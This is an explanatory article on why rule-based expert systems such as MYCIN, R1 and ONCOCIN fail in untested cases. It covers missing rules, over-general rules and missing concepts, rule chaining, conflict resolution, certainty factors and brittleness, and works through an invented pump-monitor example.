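# Why expert systems fail in situations nobody tested, and how gaps in their knowledge can be found

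## Expert systems and the kinds of knowledge they can lack

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions in a narrow field, such as the choice of an antibiotic, from knowledge that people have written down, mostly as if-then rules. Researchers at Stanford University began building such programs in the 1960s, companies took them up in the 1980s, and hospitals still use them to show warnings to doctors. Anyone can read the individual rules, but it is much harder to predict what the program will do in a case nobody has tried. One reason is that its designers may have left out something it needs, and reading the existing rules does not reveal what is missing.

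The word "expert" implies competence within a narrow specialty, according to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*. Some people prefer "knowledge-based system", which leaves open whether the knowledge amounts to expertise, but the difference does not matter here. It matters more that the system's knowledge is written out explicitly. In their example, an ordinary payroll program also contains knowledge of taxes, but its programmer has built that knowledge into procedures that do one job. A payroll system with its tax rules written out separately could also use them to calculate the effect of two more deductions.

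### Where expert systems came from and where they run now

Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started the DENDRAL project at Stanford in the mid-1960s. DENDRAL worked out the structure of unknown organic compounds from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that bombards a sample with electrons and produces data on the fragments. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book on the Stanford work, describes DENDRAL as the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general methods of problem solving. In his *Foreword* to the same book, Newell noted that the Stanford group liked to call DENDRAL the original expert system, but he called its successor MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, the "granddaddy".

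Expert systems then spread to industry. In 1978 the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation and a group at Carnegie Mellon University began work on R1, later renamed XCON. The system checked customers' orders for computers and worked out how the 90 or so components of each machine fitted together. Bobrow and colleagues reported in 1986 that XCON configured over 97 percent of the orders for one family of machines, and that it had grown from about 700 rules to about 3,500.

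Expert systems are still in use, although the term has since gone out of fashion. Janumpally, Nanua and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education*, write that most current clinical decision support, the software that advises doctors as they work, consists of rule-based expert systems that display alerts. The rule sets can be large. Zhou, Karipineni and colleagues (2012), in *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments*, counted about 2,800 drug interaction rules at one Boston hospital group, in only one of the ten tools its staff used for writing rules. Outside medicine, if-then rules also run in software that checks benefit eligibility, computes taxes or monitors equipment, usually under a name such as "rule engine".

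### The parts of an expert system

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base stores rules and facts about the field, and the inference engine applies them to the facts of a case. Each item of input about the case, such as a symptom, a laboratory result or a sensor reading, is called a finding. Each rule has conditions and a conclusion. When the known facts satisfy the conditions, the rule fires, meaning the engine adds the conclusion to the known facts. The new fact may then satisfy a condition of another rule.

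The rules usually come from long sessions between an expert and a knowledge engineer, the person who puts the expert's knowledge into the program's notation. Omissions can occur at any stage. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, mention experts whose knowledge is incomplete, experts and engineers who misunderstand each other without noticing, and typing mistakes.

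### An invented example: the pump monitor

The following example is invented, and small enough to check by hand. A pump pushes water out through two pipes, one of which has a valve. Either pipe on its own can carry the normal flow, so the pump can run properly with the valve open or closed. A tiny expert system monitors the pump from three yes/no findings: whether the pump is hot, whether the flow is low, and whether the valve is open. Its knowledge base has three rules:

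- Rule 1: if the pump is hot and the flow is low, then there is a blockage.
- Rule 2: if there is a blockage and the valve is open, then shut down.
- Rule 3: if the pump is not hot, then continue.

Suppose the temperature is high, the flow is low and the valve is open. An engine that reasons forward starts from these findings, so Rule 1 fires and adds "blockage" to the known facts. The blockage and the open valve then satisfy Rule 2, which produces "shut down". No single rule connects the temperature to the shutdown; they are connected only because Rule 2 uses Rule 1's conclusion.

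An engine that reasons backward starts from a question, in this case whether to shut the pump down. It looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds Rule 2, which requires a blockage and an open valve. Rule 1 can establish a blockage, so the engine looks up the temperature and the flow, or asks the operator for them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls the two procedures forward chaining and backward chaining, and notes that the logic is equally valid in both but the behaviour is quite different. A backward engine collects only the findings that bear on its question. If the pump is cool, it can abandon Rule 1 at the first condition without checking the flow.

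Three yes/no findings allow eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2). For each combination, the table shows the result of forward reasoning and what an experienced engineer would do.

| Row | Hot | Low flow | Valve open | What the rules produce | What an engineer would do | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | blockage, shut down | shut down | none |
| B | yes | yes | no | blockage, no action | open the valve and look again | missing rule |
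| C | yes | no | yes | nothing | look for the source of the heat | missing rule |
| D | yes | no | no | nothing | look for the source of the heat | missing rule |
| E | no | yes | yes | continue | investigate the low flow | over-general rule |
| F | no | yes | no | continue | investigate the low flow | over-general rule |
| G | no | no | yes | continue | continue | none visible |
| H | no | no | no | continue | continue | none visible |

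### Missing rules, over-general rules and missing concepts

A knowledge gap is knowledge that the system lacks but needs for some situation it may encounter. A situation is one combination of findings plus everything else that is true in the world but not included in the findings. One row of the table can therefore cover more than one situation. Row G, for example, covers both a pump with a new seal and a pump with a worn one.

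In rows B, C and D the monitor has a **missing rule**. The findings are all there, but no rule leads from them to an action. In row B the engine concludes that there is a blockage and then stops, because Rule 2 deals only with an open valve. An engineer would open the valve, since the second pipe may be clear. In rows C and D no rule fires. Whoever wrote the rules thought of heat as a sign of blockage and did not consider a pump that runs hot for some other reason, such as a dry bearing.

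Suwa and colleagues found a similar case in a real system, ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on experimental cancer treatments. One group of its rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan in one chemotherapy. The dose depended on whether the patient's blood counts called for a reduction, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. These conditions give eight combinations, and at one point during ONCOCIN's development, two of them had no rule. In both, the blood counts called for a lower dose. The group found the gaps with a program that lists the combinations automatically. An expert has to check the results of such a program, because some combinations, such as pregnant men in a list of patient types, don't need a rule.

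The wrong answers in rows E and F come from an **over-general rule**, one that lacks a needed condition or exception. Rule 3 treats every cool pump as healthy. Most cool pumps probably are, and an engineer reading the rule on its own might well approve it. But a cool pump that moves little water may have a worn impeller or be drawing in air, and "continue" is bad advice in either case. Bobrow and colleagues observed that systems of this type concentrate on a single task and often do not specify the limits of the knowledge they contain. Rule 3, for example, does not state which cases its author meant it to cover.

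The group that maintained R1 at Digital used this distinction when it sorted reported problems. Its categories included incomplete configuration knowledge and incorrect configuration knowledge, and a particular person was responsible for the repairs in each. Someone can fill a gap by adding knowledge, but to correct an error they have to find and change what is already in the knowledge base, which may disrupt cases that the system handles well.

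The third kind of gap is a **missing concept**, which means that the system has no finding or term for something that matters. This kind of gap does not show up in the table. Suppose that the pump's seal is leaking while the pump stays cool, the flow stays normal and the valve is open. The monitor produces "continue", as row G specifies. No finding or rule mentions the seal, so someone would have to add a new finding before anyone could write the correct rule.

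Hospitals have met this problem too. Zhou and colleagues judged that none of the specialised rule-writing tools at their hospital group could handle genomic data, so a rule linking a drug to a patient's genes would have required changing the tools. Janumpally and colleagues list incomplete description of the clinical context as a common weakness of rule-based alerts. Careless rules may explain some of this, but some presumably arises because the system has no way to take in certain facts about the patient.

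Repairing the system can turn one of the three kinds of gap into another. If an engineer fits a leak sensor and adds "seal leaking" as a fourth finding, the table grows to sixteen rows, eight of them with a leak. The old rules still apply, so Rule 3 produces "continue" in the four leak rows where the pump is cool. The missing concept has become an over-general rule, and it remains one until somebody also edits Rule 3 to account for leaks.

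### Faults, failures and what the operator sees

A fault is a defect in a system, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that results when an input triggers the fault. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault dormant until an input activates it. Rule 3 is faulty from the day someone types it in, but the monitor fails only when the pump is cool and the flow is low. The paper also counts omissions as faults, so a missing rule can be a fault too.

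They also judge failure by the system's purpose, which may differ from what its specification describes. By that standard, the monitor in the leaking seal case fails its users even if it meets a specification that mentions only heat, flow and the valve. The fault in that case lies in the specification.

What the operator sees depends on both the kind of gap and what the program does when it has no conclusion. In row C, the monitor as described so far produces nothing. This silence is dangerous if the operator takes a blank screen to mean a healthy pump. Suppose a programmer adds an instruction to display "no advice for this case, call an engineer" when no rule has produced an action. Row C then ends in a refusal. The knowledge is still missing, but the operator has a warning, and Avižienis and colleagues would class this as a signalled failure.

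The same instruction does not help in row E, because a rule has fired and an action exists, so the program does not refuse. The operator sees "continue" in the same type as in row G, where the advice is sound, and it looks just as authoritative. This is a confident wrong answer, or unsignalled failure, and the leaking seal also produces one.

Programmers can change which of these outcomes a gap produces without adding any knowledge about pumps. ONCOCIN had default rules, which its engine tried only after all the other rules for the same conclusion had failed. In the pump monitor, a default of "continue" would fill rows B, C and D. The monitor would then answer all eight combinations, five of them wrongly. If a programmer instead tightened Rule 3 to require normal flow as well, rows E and F would go blank, leaving five blank rows and no wrong answers. With an operator standing by, five blanks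 are probably better than five wrong answers. For an unattended pump the difference may be small, since a hot pump with normal flow keeps running in both versions.

Backward reasoning has a similar problem. In row C, an engine working backward from "shut down" cannot establish it, because it cannot establish a blockage. If the program displays "no" whenever it cannot establish something, the operator sees a firm answer when the engine only had no more rules to try.

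### Verification and validation

Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* gives the conventional distinction between verification, which checks whether a system meets its specified requirements, and validation, which checks whether it meets its users' actual requirements. Verifying a knowledge base means checking formally stated properties, for example that no two rules contradict each other or that every combination of findings has a rule. Validating it means gathering evidence that the system does what users need in the real task. Preece regards verification as essentially objective and validation as partly a matter of judgement.

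Verification can check the property "every combination of findings leads to an action". The pump monitor violates it in rows B, C and D, so verification finds the missing rules. Rows E and F pass because "continue" is an action. Adding the requirement that the monitor must never produce "continue" while the flow is low catches those two rows as well. Preece describes minimum requirements of this sort, which often state what a system must never do. His example is a program for loading vehicles that must never produce a dangerously unbalanced load. Verification can therefore expose an over-general rule if someone has stated the requirement that the rule breaks.

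No such check can reveal that the monitor lacks knowledge of leaking seals, because the properties being checked refer only to heat, flow and the valve. To find that gap, somebody has to compare the monitor's advice with the condition of real pumps, including some that leak.

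## Why readable rules produce behaviour their authors cannot predict

In a few minutes, a reader can work out by hand what the pump monitor does in all eight of its cases. Nobody can do that for a system of useful size, even if every rule is as easy to read as Rule 3. There are too many cases, and the answer in each depends on how the rules act together, which a reader cannot see from any single rule.

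### Chains of rules

In the pump monitor, the temperature affects the shutdown only through a chain of two rules. *Knowledge Technologies* (2008) gives an example with a longer chain:

- Vortex rule: if the flow pressure is above 20 and the flow is rippling, then the flow is a vortex.
- Stability rule: if the P-valve is open or the flow is a vortex, then the flow is unstable.
- Valve rule: if the core temperature is below 90 and the flow is unstable, then open the U-valve.

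Suppose the pressure is 30, the flow is rippling, the core temperature is 80 and the P-valve is closed. The vortex, stability and valve rules fire in turn, and the U-valve opens. Pressure does not appear in the valve rule, yet at a pressure of 20 the U-valve would have stayed shut because the vortex rule would not have fired. If the P-valve is open, pressure makes no difference, because the flow counts as unstable at any pressure. A reader therefore needs all three rules and the position of the P-valve to tell how pressure affects the U-valve.

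Chains can also produce contradictions that nobody would find by comparing rules two at a time. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, gives a set of five rules, four of which matter here:

- If P or Q, then A.
- If Q or R, then B.
- If A, then D.
- If B, then not D.

The last two rules reach opposite conclusions from different conditions, so they conflict only when A and B are both true. The other two rules make A and B both true whenever Q is true, and the system then concludes both D and not D. Rushby used this example to criticise the checking programs of his day, which looked for inconsistency between pairs of rules and would have missed this one. Later researchers used model checkers, which are programs that explore the states a system can reach. *Verification of confliction and unreachability in rule-based expert systems with model checking*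 (2014) describes using one to check whether a system can reach two rules with opposite conclusions.

### Conflict resolution

The conditions of several rules often hold at once. Programmers call these rules the conflict set. According to *An Approach to the Implementation of Overlapping Rules in Standard ML*, engines typically fire only one of them, because the rules might change the stored facts in incompatible ways. The method of choosing that rule is called conflict resolution. For example, an engine may choose the first rule in the list or the one with the most conditions.

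Suppose someone wants to repair the pump monitor in rows E and F, where the pump is cool, the flow is low and the monitor wrongly advises "continue". They add one rule:

- Rule 4: if the flow is low, then investigate the flow.

Suppose that at each step the engine fires the first unused rule in the list whose conditions hold, and that it stops once it has an action. If Rule 4 is at the bottom of the list, Rule 3 still fires first on a cool pump, and rows E and F stay wrong. If Rule 4 is at the top, rows E and F come out right, but row A goes wrong. In row A the pump is hot, the flow is low and the valve is open, so the monitor should shut the pump down, but Rule 4 fires first, the engine stops with "investigate the flow", and the pump keeps running. Putting Rule 4 between Rules 1 and 2 gives the same wrong answer in row A, one step later. Rule 4 gives the right answer in all three rows only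 between Rules 2 and 3, and a reader who doesn't know how the engine picks rules cannot work this out.

Compton (2004, *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*) describes how, in practice, engineers adjust the rules until the conflict resolution strategy gives the right conclusion. Some conditions in a finished rule may therefore be there only to control whether it is chosen over another rule, and the next engineer can't easily tell which ones.

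Rushby warned that small changes in the form of the input may also affect the engine's choice, so that very similar cases get very different answers. He proposed a test mode in which the engine follows every successful line of reasoning and reports all the results. The commercial engines of 1988 had no such mode, though some let a tester repeat a case under different strategies.

### Certainty factors

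Many expert systems must reason from inconclusive evidence. MYCIN's designers gave each rule a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how much the rule's conditions should raise or lower belief in its conclusion. When two rules with positive factors *a* and *b* support the same conclusion, the engine combines them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). For example, factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

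Suppose the pump monitor used certainty factors and had these two rules:

- If the casing is hot, then there is a blockage (0.6).
- If the outlet pipe is hot, then there is a blockage (0.6).

Suppose also that the system shuts the pump down when belief in a blockage exceeds 0.8. One hot reading gives 0.6, so the pump keeps running, but two give 0.84, so it stops. If the casing and the outlet nearly always heat up together, though, the second reading adds hardly any evidence, and belief should stay close to 0.6. The combined belief is then wrong, even though the number in each rule may be right.

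In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a paper from the 1980s that went online in 2013, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) showed that a rule can have one fixed certainty factor only if its evidence changes belief by the same amount whatever else the system knows. They write this as CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅), where H is the hypothesis, E is the new evidence, e is what the system already knows and ∅ means it knows nothing yet.

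In one of their examples, someone holds one of three urns, each equally likely. The first contains equal numbers of black and white balls, the second only white balls and the third only black ones. The person draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. Consider the rule "if the ball is black, then this is the mixed urn". If the first ball is black, belief in the mixed urn should not change, because a black ball has a one-in-two chance whether the urn is the mixed one or one of the other two. The correct factor is therefore 0. But if the first ball is white, the urn cannot be the all-black one, so a black ball on the second draw proves that it is the mixed urn. The correct factor is then 1, so no fixed number suits both cases.

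According to Heckerman and Horvitz, the assumption fails whenever there are more than two mutually exclusive hypotheses, as is normal in diagnosis, and also when one finding bears on two hypotheses. For example, a burglar alarm suggests a burglary, but less strongly once the radio has reported an earthquake that could have set it off.

It is less clear how much harm this did in working systems. Rushby reports that MYCIN's developers varied the certainty factors and found that the exact values made little difference. That suggests small errors in the numbers mattered little, but it doesn't show what happens when two rules count the same evidence twice, because that error remains even if both numbers are exactly right.

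### New rules and old ones

Advocates of rule-based systems often said that people could add or delete a rule without modifying the others. Heckerman and Horvitz pointed out that this claim conflates two ideas. Rules are *syntactically* modular if the engine still works after such a change without anyone rewriting the other rules. They are *semantically* modular if the other rules also remain correct. Rules with certainty factors are usually only syntactically modular. For example, 0.6 was a sensible factor for the rule about the hot casing until someone added the rule about the hot outlet pipe. The two factors together now overstate the evidence, so at least one of them should be lower.

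Heckerman and Horvitz accept that purely logical rules are different. If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, and no rule added later can make that false. But a rule can remain true and still stop firing in cases where it used to fire, as Rule 2 does in row A when Rule 4 is above it.

The same thing can happen in engines that answer "no" to whatever they cannot establish, a practice called the closed world assumption. Imagine a pump monitor with these rules:

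- If the pump is hot and the flow is low, then there is a blockage.
- If there is no blockage, then continue.

An engineer who has just dealt with a jammed impeller adds the rule "if the motor draws a high current, then there is a blockage". But electric motors also briefly draw a high current whenever they start. The monitor now diagnoses a blockage at every start and stops advising "continue", although nobody edited the rule that gives this advice. If the engineer tests the new rule only on jammed pumps, it will seem to work perfectly.

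Rushby thought the main difficulty in maintaining rule-based systems was understanding the overall effect of a proposed change. This difficulty grows faster than the number of rules. A knowledge base of 700 rules contains about 245,000 pairs of rules, and one of 3,500, the size R1 reached, contains about 6.1 million. The rules in most pairs do not affect each other, but somebody has to find the pairs that do, and Rushby's four rules show that checking pairs is not enough.

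### Counting the combinations

An alternative to predicting the behaviour from the rules is to run the system on every case and look at the answers. With 25 yes/no findings, there are 2^25 (about 34 million) combinations. In most fields a finding may also be unknown, for instance because a laboratory has not yet returned a result. Each finding then has three possible values, and the number of combinations rises to 3^25 (about 850 billion).

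An expert who spent one minute on each case and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to go through the 34 million, and about 7 million years for the 850 billion. A computer running a million cases a second would finish the smaller set in 34 seconds and the larger in about ten days, but someone would still have to decide which of its answers were wrong. By comparison, Rushby counted ten cases in MYCIN's formal evaluation and fifty in R1's.

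The count somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some combinations never occur and many differ only in findings that are irrelevant to the question. If the 25 findings fell into five separate groups of five, and no rule connected one group with another, an expert could check five tables of 32 rows each, or 160 rows. Real knowledge bases seldom divide so neatly. Rushby describes a method by Froscher and Jacob that sorts rules into closely related groups and requires developers to document every fact that passes between groups. An engineer who changed a rule would then have to understand only that rule's group, provided the documented facts still held. Froscher and Jacob had planned experiments to test how useful this was.

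### Parnas's charge and Rushby's reply

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against nuclear missiles. He submitted eight essays with his resignation, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), on why nobody would be able to trust that software. In the one on artificial intelligence, he attacked the practice of asking experts for their rules of thumb and programming a computer to follow them. He wrote that the rules turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Programmers then add another rule whenever they find a case the old ones do not handle, and the usual result is "a program whose behavior is poorly understood and hard to predict". He trusted such programs even less than badly structured conventional ones.

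Parnas offered little evidence. He said that the rule-based programs he had closely examined handled a few obvious cases and failed in general, but he didn't name them. He also mentioned a paper that described R1 as a maintenance nightmare. Others shared his worry, including Margaret Boden. In *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), edited by Trappl and Vasko, she expected that developers could improve expert systems bit by bit only until the interactions among independently added rules became too hard to control. The high-current rule shows how this can start, because it did damage in a case its author hadn't written it for.

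Ordinary software also has far too many possible inputs to test. A payroll program with 25 yes/no inputs has the same 34 million combinations. Parnas emphasized this problem in another of the essays. He explained that in a traditional engineering product that works by continuous quantities, small changes in the input cause small changes in the output, so engineers can test a few points and trust the mathematics in between. Software comes with no such guarantee. Even well-structured programs surprise their programmers, who cannot fully grasp all the conditions that arise when the parts interact. He also called programming in general a trial-and-error craft, so by his own account neither the number of cases nor the use of trial and error is unique to expert systems.

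Rushby instead attributed the difference to what people can specify. He quoted Parnas's charge at the start of his report and agreed that expert systems were hard to trust, but he separated the differences inherent in the task from those that come from habit. Developers of expert systems often wrote no requirements documents and did little systematic testing, but they could change those habits. They could not always change the fact that some tasks have no exact statement of the right answer. An accountant can look up the tax due in a case that nobody has tested on a payroll program, whereas the requirement for a diagnostic program may be no more precise than "as good as a human expert". People may then discover an error only much later, when they perform an autopsy or take an engine apart.

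When people can state a requirement precisely, they can sometimes check it for every case without testing each one. Rushby showed this with three rules for packing groceries into bags. With six kinds of item and up to 100 items in an order, there are about 8 × 10^77 possible orders. He asked only whether a bag could ever reach 30 pounds, the weight at which it might break. The rules allowed up to 24 small items in a bag, and a small item could weigh two pounds, so fifteen small items could reach the limit. He found this fault without running any tests, but he first had to specify that a bag must never reach 30 pounds.

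Rushby also cited a comparison by Pearce of two systems that diagnosed faults in a satellite's electrical power supply. One had 110 rules, which developers had written by hand, and it correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. The other had 75 rules, generated mechanically from a model of the power supply, and it correctly diagnosed all 14. Fourteen failures on one satellite are a small sample, but the result fits Rushby's view that the lack of an explicit model behind the rules is a bigger problem than the if-then format itself. For critical applications, he recommended abandoning rule sets that had no causal model to support them.

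Rushby's reply leaves much of Parnas's criticism unanswered. Rushby saw little prospect of a complete underlying model in fields such as medicine, where expert systems have been most prominent. And people can use a good specification to judge whether an answer is right, but not to predict which answer the rules will produce. Rushby listed conflict resolution and the treatment of uncertainty among the reasons small changes in the input can have large effects. He also quoted Denning's warning that designers of expert systems "may be unable to predict reliably their behavior in situations not tested".

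### An experiment with sixty system builders

These arguments rested mostly on experience with large programs, in which many things can go wrong at once. *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems* (Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues, late 1980s, put online in 2013) studied a problem small enough that most of those things could not go wrong. The participants were 60 volunteers at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, ranging from experienced knowledge engineers to newcomers.

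The volunteers first learned to diagnose an imaginary machine from its temperature and pressure. If both readings were high, the chance of a malfunction was 90 percent. If only one was high, it was 20 percent, and if both were normal, it was 10 percent. Nobody told the volunteers these figures. They guessed, saw the correct answer and repeated this until they were right about 85 percent of the time over 20 trials in a row, which was close to the best possible score.

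Each volunteer then built an expert system for the same task, using one of six methods of handling uncertainty. Ten people used each method. EMYCIN used MYCIN's certainty factors. PROSPECTOR, which came from a program for mineral exploration, used similar rules with two weights each. The other methods were a simplified form of probability theory, linear regression, fuzzy set theory (in which a reading can be partly "high") and Dempster-Shafer theory (which measures how strongly each reading supports each diagnosis). The volunteers tested their systems on cases they chose themselves and adjusted the systems until they were satisfied. The researchers then ran every system on 30 test cases. The table gives the proportion of correct diagnoses.

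| Method | Both readings high or both normal | One high, one normal |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| PROSPECTOR | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Simplified probability | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Linear regression | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Fuzzy sets | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 0.93 | 0.60 |

All six methods did about equally well when the readings agreed, but the EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems did very badly when the readings disagreed. The machine was working in about 80 percent of those cases, so always answering "working" would have scored about 0.80, and always answering "malfunction" about 0.20.

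Vaughan and colleagues traced the errors in these two groups to the numbers the volunteers assigned. For a normal temperature with high pressure, the average strength that people gave to a malfunction, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.8 with EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR and between 0.33 and 0.50 with the other methods. The volunteers in the two groups had not misunderstood the machine, since during training they were no more likely than the others to guess "malfunction" when the readings disagreed. Forgotten rules do not explain the errors either, because systems with explicit rules for these cases were generally less accurate than systems that relied on default values.

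The study had no direct evidence of why people chose such high numbers, but the formula for certainty factors suggests a possible reason. Suppose a volunteer writes one rule for high temperature and another for high pressure, each with a factor of 0.7. Together they give 0.91, which is about right when both readings are high, but a single high reading still gives 0.7, which is far too high. Lowering both factors to 0.2 fixes this but reduces the combined figure to 0.36, far too low for two high readings. A single rule that requires both readings to be high would avoid the problem, and both methods allowed such rules, but the volunteer would first have to realise that the separate rules were causing it. Vaughan and colleagues concluded that the developers found it hard to identify and understand how the numbers in their rules interacted.

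They cautioned that the result might not apply to real experts, who have years of experience, because the volunteers had learned an artificial task from practice trials. The disadvantage of rules might also disappear in more complex problems. At least one person built a very accurate system with each method, so neither method made good performance impossible. But the number of combinations cannot explain the errors. There were only two readings, each either normal or high, so the volunteers could have tried all four combinations, and they decided for themselves when to stop testing.

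## Brittleness: failure just outside what the system knows

Unlike the volunteers' imaginary machine with its two readings, many real tasks produce cases that a system's builders never imagined. An expert system is brittle if its performance falls sharply, usually without warning, just outside the cases its builders had in mind. The term covers serious failures on new cases that look much like the old ones, but not an antibiotic adviser's inability to repair cars.

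John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that expert systems are brittle in that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers first planned and usually do not recognise their own limitations.

A system can have one weakness without the other. The pump monitor shows a "no advice" message to warn the operator when no rule fires, but this doesn't make the monitor easier to extend to a different kind of pump. R1 grew to several times its original size, so its developers could evidently extend it, but adding rules about computer parts does not make a program report the orders that its rules get wrong.

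### MYCIN, cholera and the unknown bacterium

MYCIN advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, and in a trial against physicians it did about as well as specialists. McCarthy wrote that if a doctor told MYCIN a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over.

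Cholera kills through loss of fluid. McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge*, part of the same lecture, points out that the damaged intestines go on losing fluid while the antibiotic works on the bacteria. MYCIN could not represent these two processes happening at the same time. Its rules went straight from the findings to a treatment, without predicting what would happen to the patient in the meantime. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of each treatment, but the program contained only their conclusions. It could store information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not about illness or death.

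The cholera case, like the leaking seal in the pump monitor, therefore shows a missing concept. A programmer could add a rule that recommends fluids whenever the doctor reports cholera bacteria, but the rule would work only for cholera. To handle every infection that can kill before the drug takes effect, MYCIN would need terms for how fast an illness progresses and how fast a treatment acts.

MYCIN also lacked a concept for the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which researchers came to understand only after the program was complete. Adding it would have meant writing rules for diagnosing and treating the infection as well as entering the name. But when a doctor entered a bacterium that was new to it, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response", so the doctor knew at once that the program couldn't help and could consult someone else.

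MYCIN could give this warning because the doctor typed the missing term and the program could check it against a list. In the cholera case, the doctor enters only terms that MYCIN accepts. The cholera answer is more dangerous than the refusal because it looks like good advice, and no check on the input can reveal missing knowledge that the program never uses.

Even MYCIN's refusal to accept an unfamiliar name helps only if the doctor already suspects the new bacterium. If nobody has identified the organism, the doctor has no such name to type, and MYCIN would presumably choose among the bacteria in its knowledge base.

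The harm also depends on who is using the program. McCarthy expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and to look elsewhere for how to treat it. He had asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes for doctors' microcomputers, and they disagreed. Some approved, as long as someone kept the program up to date with new tests, diagnoses and antibiotics. Others thought it was far from usable outside experiments, because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that this view came partly from programmers' habit of thinking that users are idiots. In the discussion printed with his *Common Sense Reasoning*, he said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own.

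Relying on the user works less well when the user is overloaded. *Robustness and Transparency in Intelligent Systems*, Randall Davis's 1980s paper about NASA's planned space station, gives two examples. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, so many alarms went off that operators could not interpret them and had trouble even noticing some, because the alarms masked one another. On the ninth shuttle mission, one alarm went off more than 250,000 times in three days, or about once a second, because of an unexpected sensitivity to temperature in one piece of equipment and an oversight in the software. Unlike a doctor with one patient and one page of advice, an operator in either of these situations does not have time to notice that something is missing.

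### Rules that record what follows but not why

Davis traced brittleness to the kind of knowledge that experts put into rules, which he called empirical association. Experts have seen that certain findings tend to go with a certain conclusion, but often cannot explain why. His example is a rule that a college student with fatigue, fever and a sore throat probably has mononucleosis. Such a rule is useful even if nobody can describe the physiology behind it, and expert systems owe much of their success to collecting large numbers of these rules in fields that have no good theory.

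The system cannot recognize a case that almost matches a rule. Suppose a medical rule requires the patient to be between 17 and 21 years old, and a patient is 16 years and 11 months old. The condition is false, so the rule doesn't fire. A doctor would apply it anyway, because the human body does not change abruptly on a birthday. Davis compared this with a rule that a tax return is late if the postmark is after April 15. That limit is exact, so a return postmarked one day after it is late. Both rules compare a value with a limit, but the notation doesn't show that one limit is approximate and the other exact.

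A programmer could replace the age limit with a sliding scale, as in the fuzzy set method, so that the rule still partly applies at 16 years and 11 months. But someone would have to decide which limits to soften and by how much, which requires knowing why each limit is there.

The reason behind a rule also determines what counts as a near match. Suppose the mononucleosis rule works because the infection spreads easily among young people who live close together. A young soldier in barracks is then a near match, although he is not a student. The rule produces no diagnosis for him, so the system is missing a rule. A student who lives alone is a poor match, although she satisfies the condition. The rule still produces the usual diagnosis with the usual confidence, so it may be over-general. Both errors arise because the rule uses "college student" in place of a cause that nobody wrote down.

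Even a very simple program depends on unwritten assumptions of this kind. Davis mentions a program that displays a warning when carbon dioxide in a cabin exceeds a set level. It works only if the gas is evenly spread, so that the sensor's reading holds for the whole cabin. If the air stops circulating in one corner, a crew member there could be breathing too much carbon dioxide while the program shows no warning.

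Davis did not expect better software engineering to solve this problem. Program verification, for example, can't help with an event that nobody anticipated, because the specification doesn't include it. Researchers in the 1980s saw more promise in giving systems common sense and in giving them models of how things work.

### Common sense as a cure

McCarthy favoured common sense, meaning the knowledge and reasoning ability that almost everyone has. He doubted that if-then rules could express it adequately. For example, people know that colliding objects often make a noise. *Common Sense Knowledge* lists several uses for this fact, such as making a noise, avoiding one, explaining one or explaining why there wasn't one. A rule ties the fact to one of these uses, so a system needs a separate rule for each.

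Common sense also requires a way to handle exceptions. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, but people do withdraw conclusions when they learn more. Someone who hears that a friend has a car may plan to ask for a ride, then drop the plan on hearing that the car is being repaired. Researchers call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic. McCarthy had developed a formal version of it called circumscription, which assumes that things are normal unless some statement implies otherwise. A programmer can then put the statement that birds fly in a knowledge base and later add penguins as an exception without rewriting it.

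This makes an over-general rule easier to repair, but it does not find the missing exception. If nobody has written that ostriches can't fly, the system concludes that they can, and it has no basis for treating that conclusion as less certain than the same conclusion about sparrows.

The larger difficulty was the amount of knowledge required. In 1984 Douglas Lenat launched Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) described the two major limitations of large software as the labour needed to build it and its brittleness on problems its builders had not foreseen. Lenat and his colleagues planned to spend the next decade building a large knowledge base of facts about the real world, which they hypothesised might overcome both limitations.

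A later paper on the project, *Common Sense Reasoning – From Cyc to Intelligent Assistant*, illustrates the idea with a program for diagnosing skin diseases. The program has many useful rules about skin, but no rule that inanimate objects don't get diseases. If someone described the spots on a rusty car, it could treat them as a rash. With Cyc's general knowledge, it might infer that a car has no skin.

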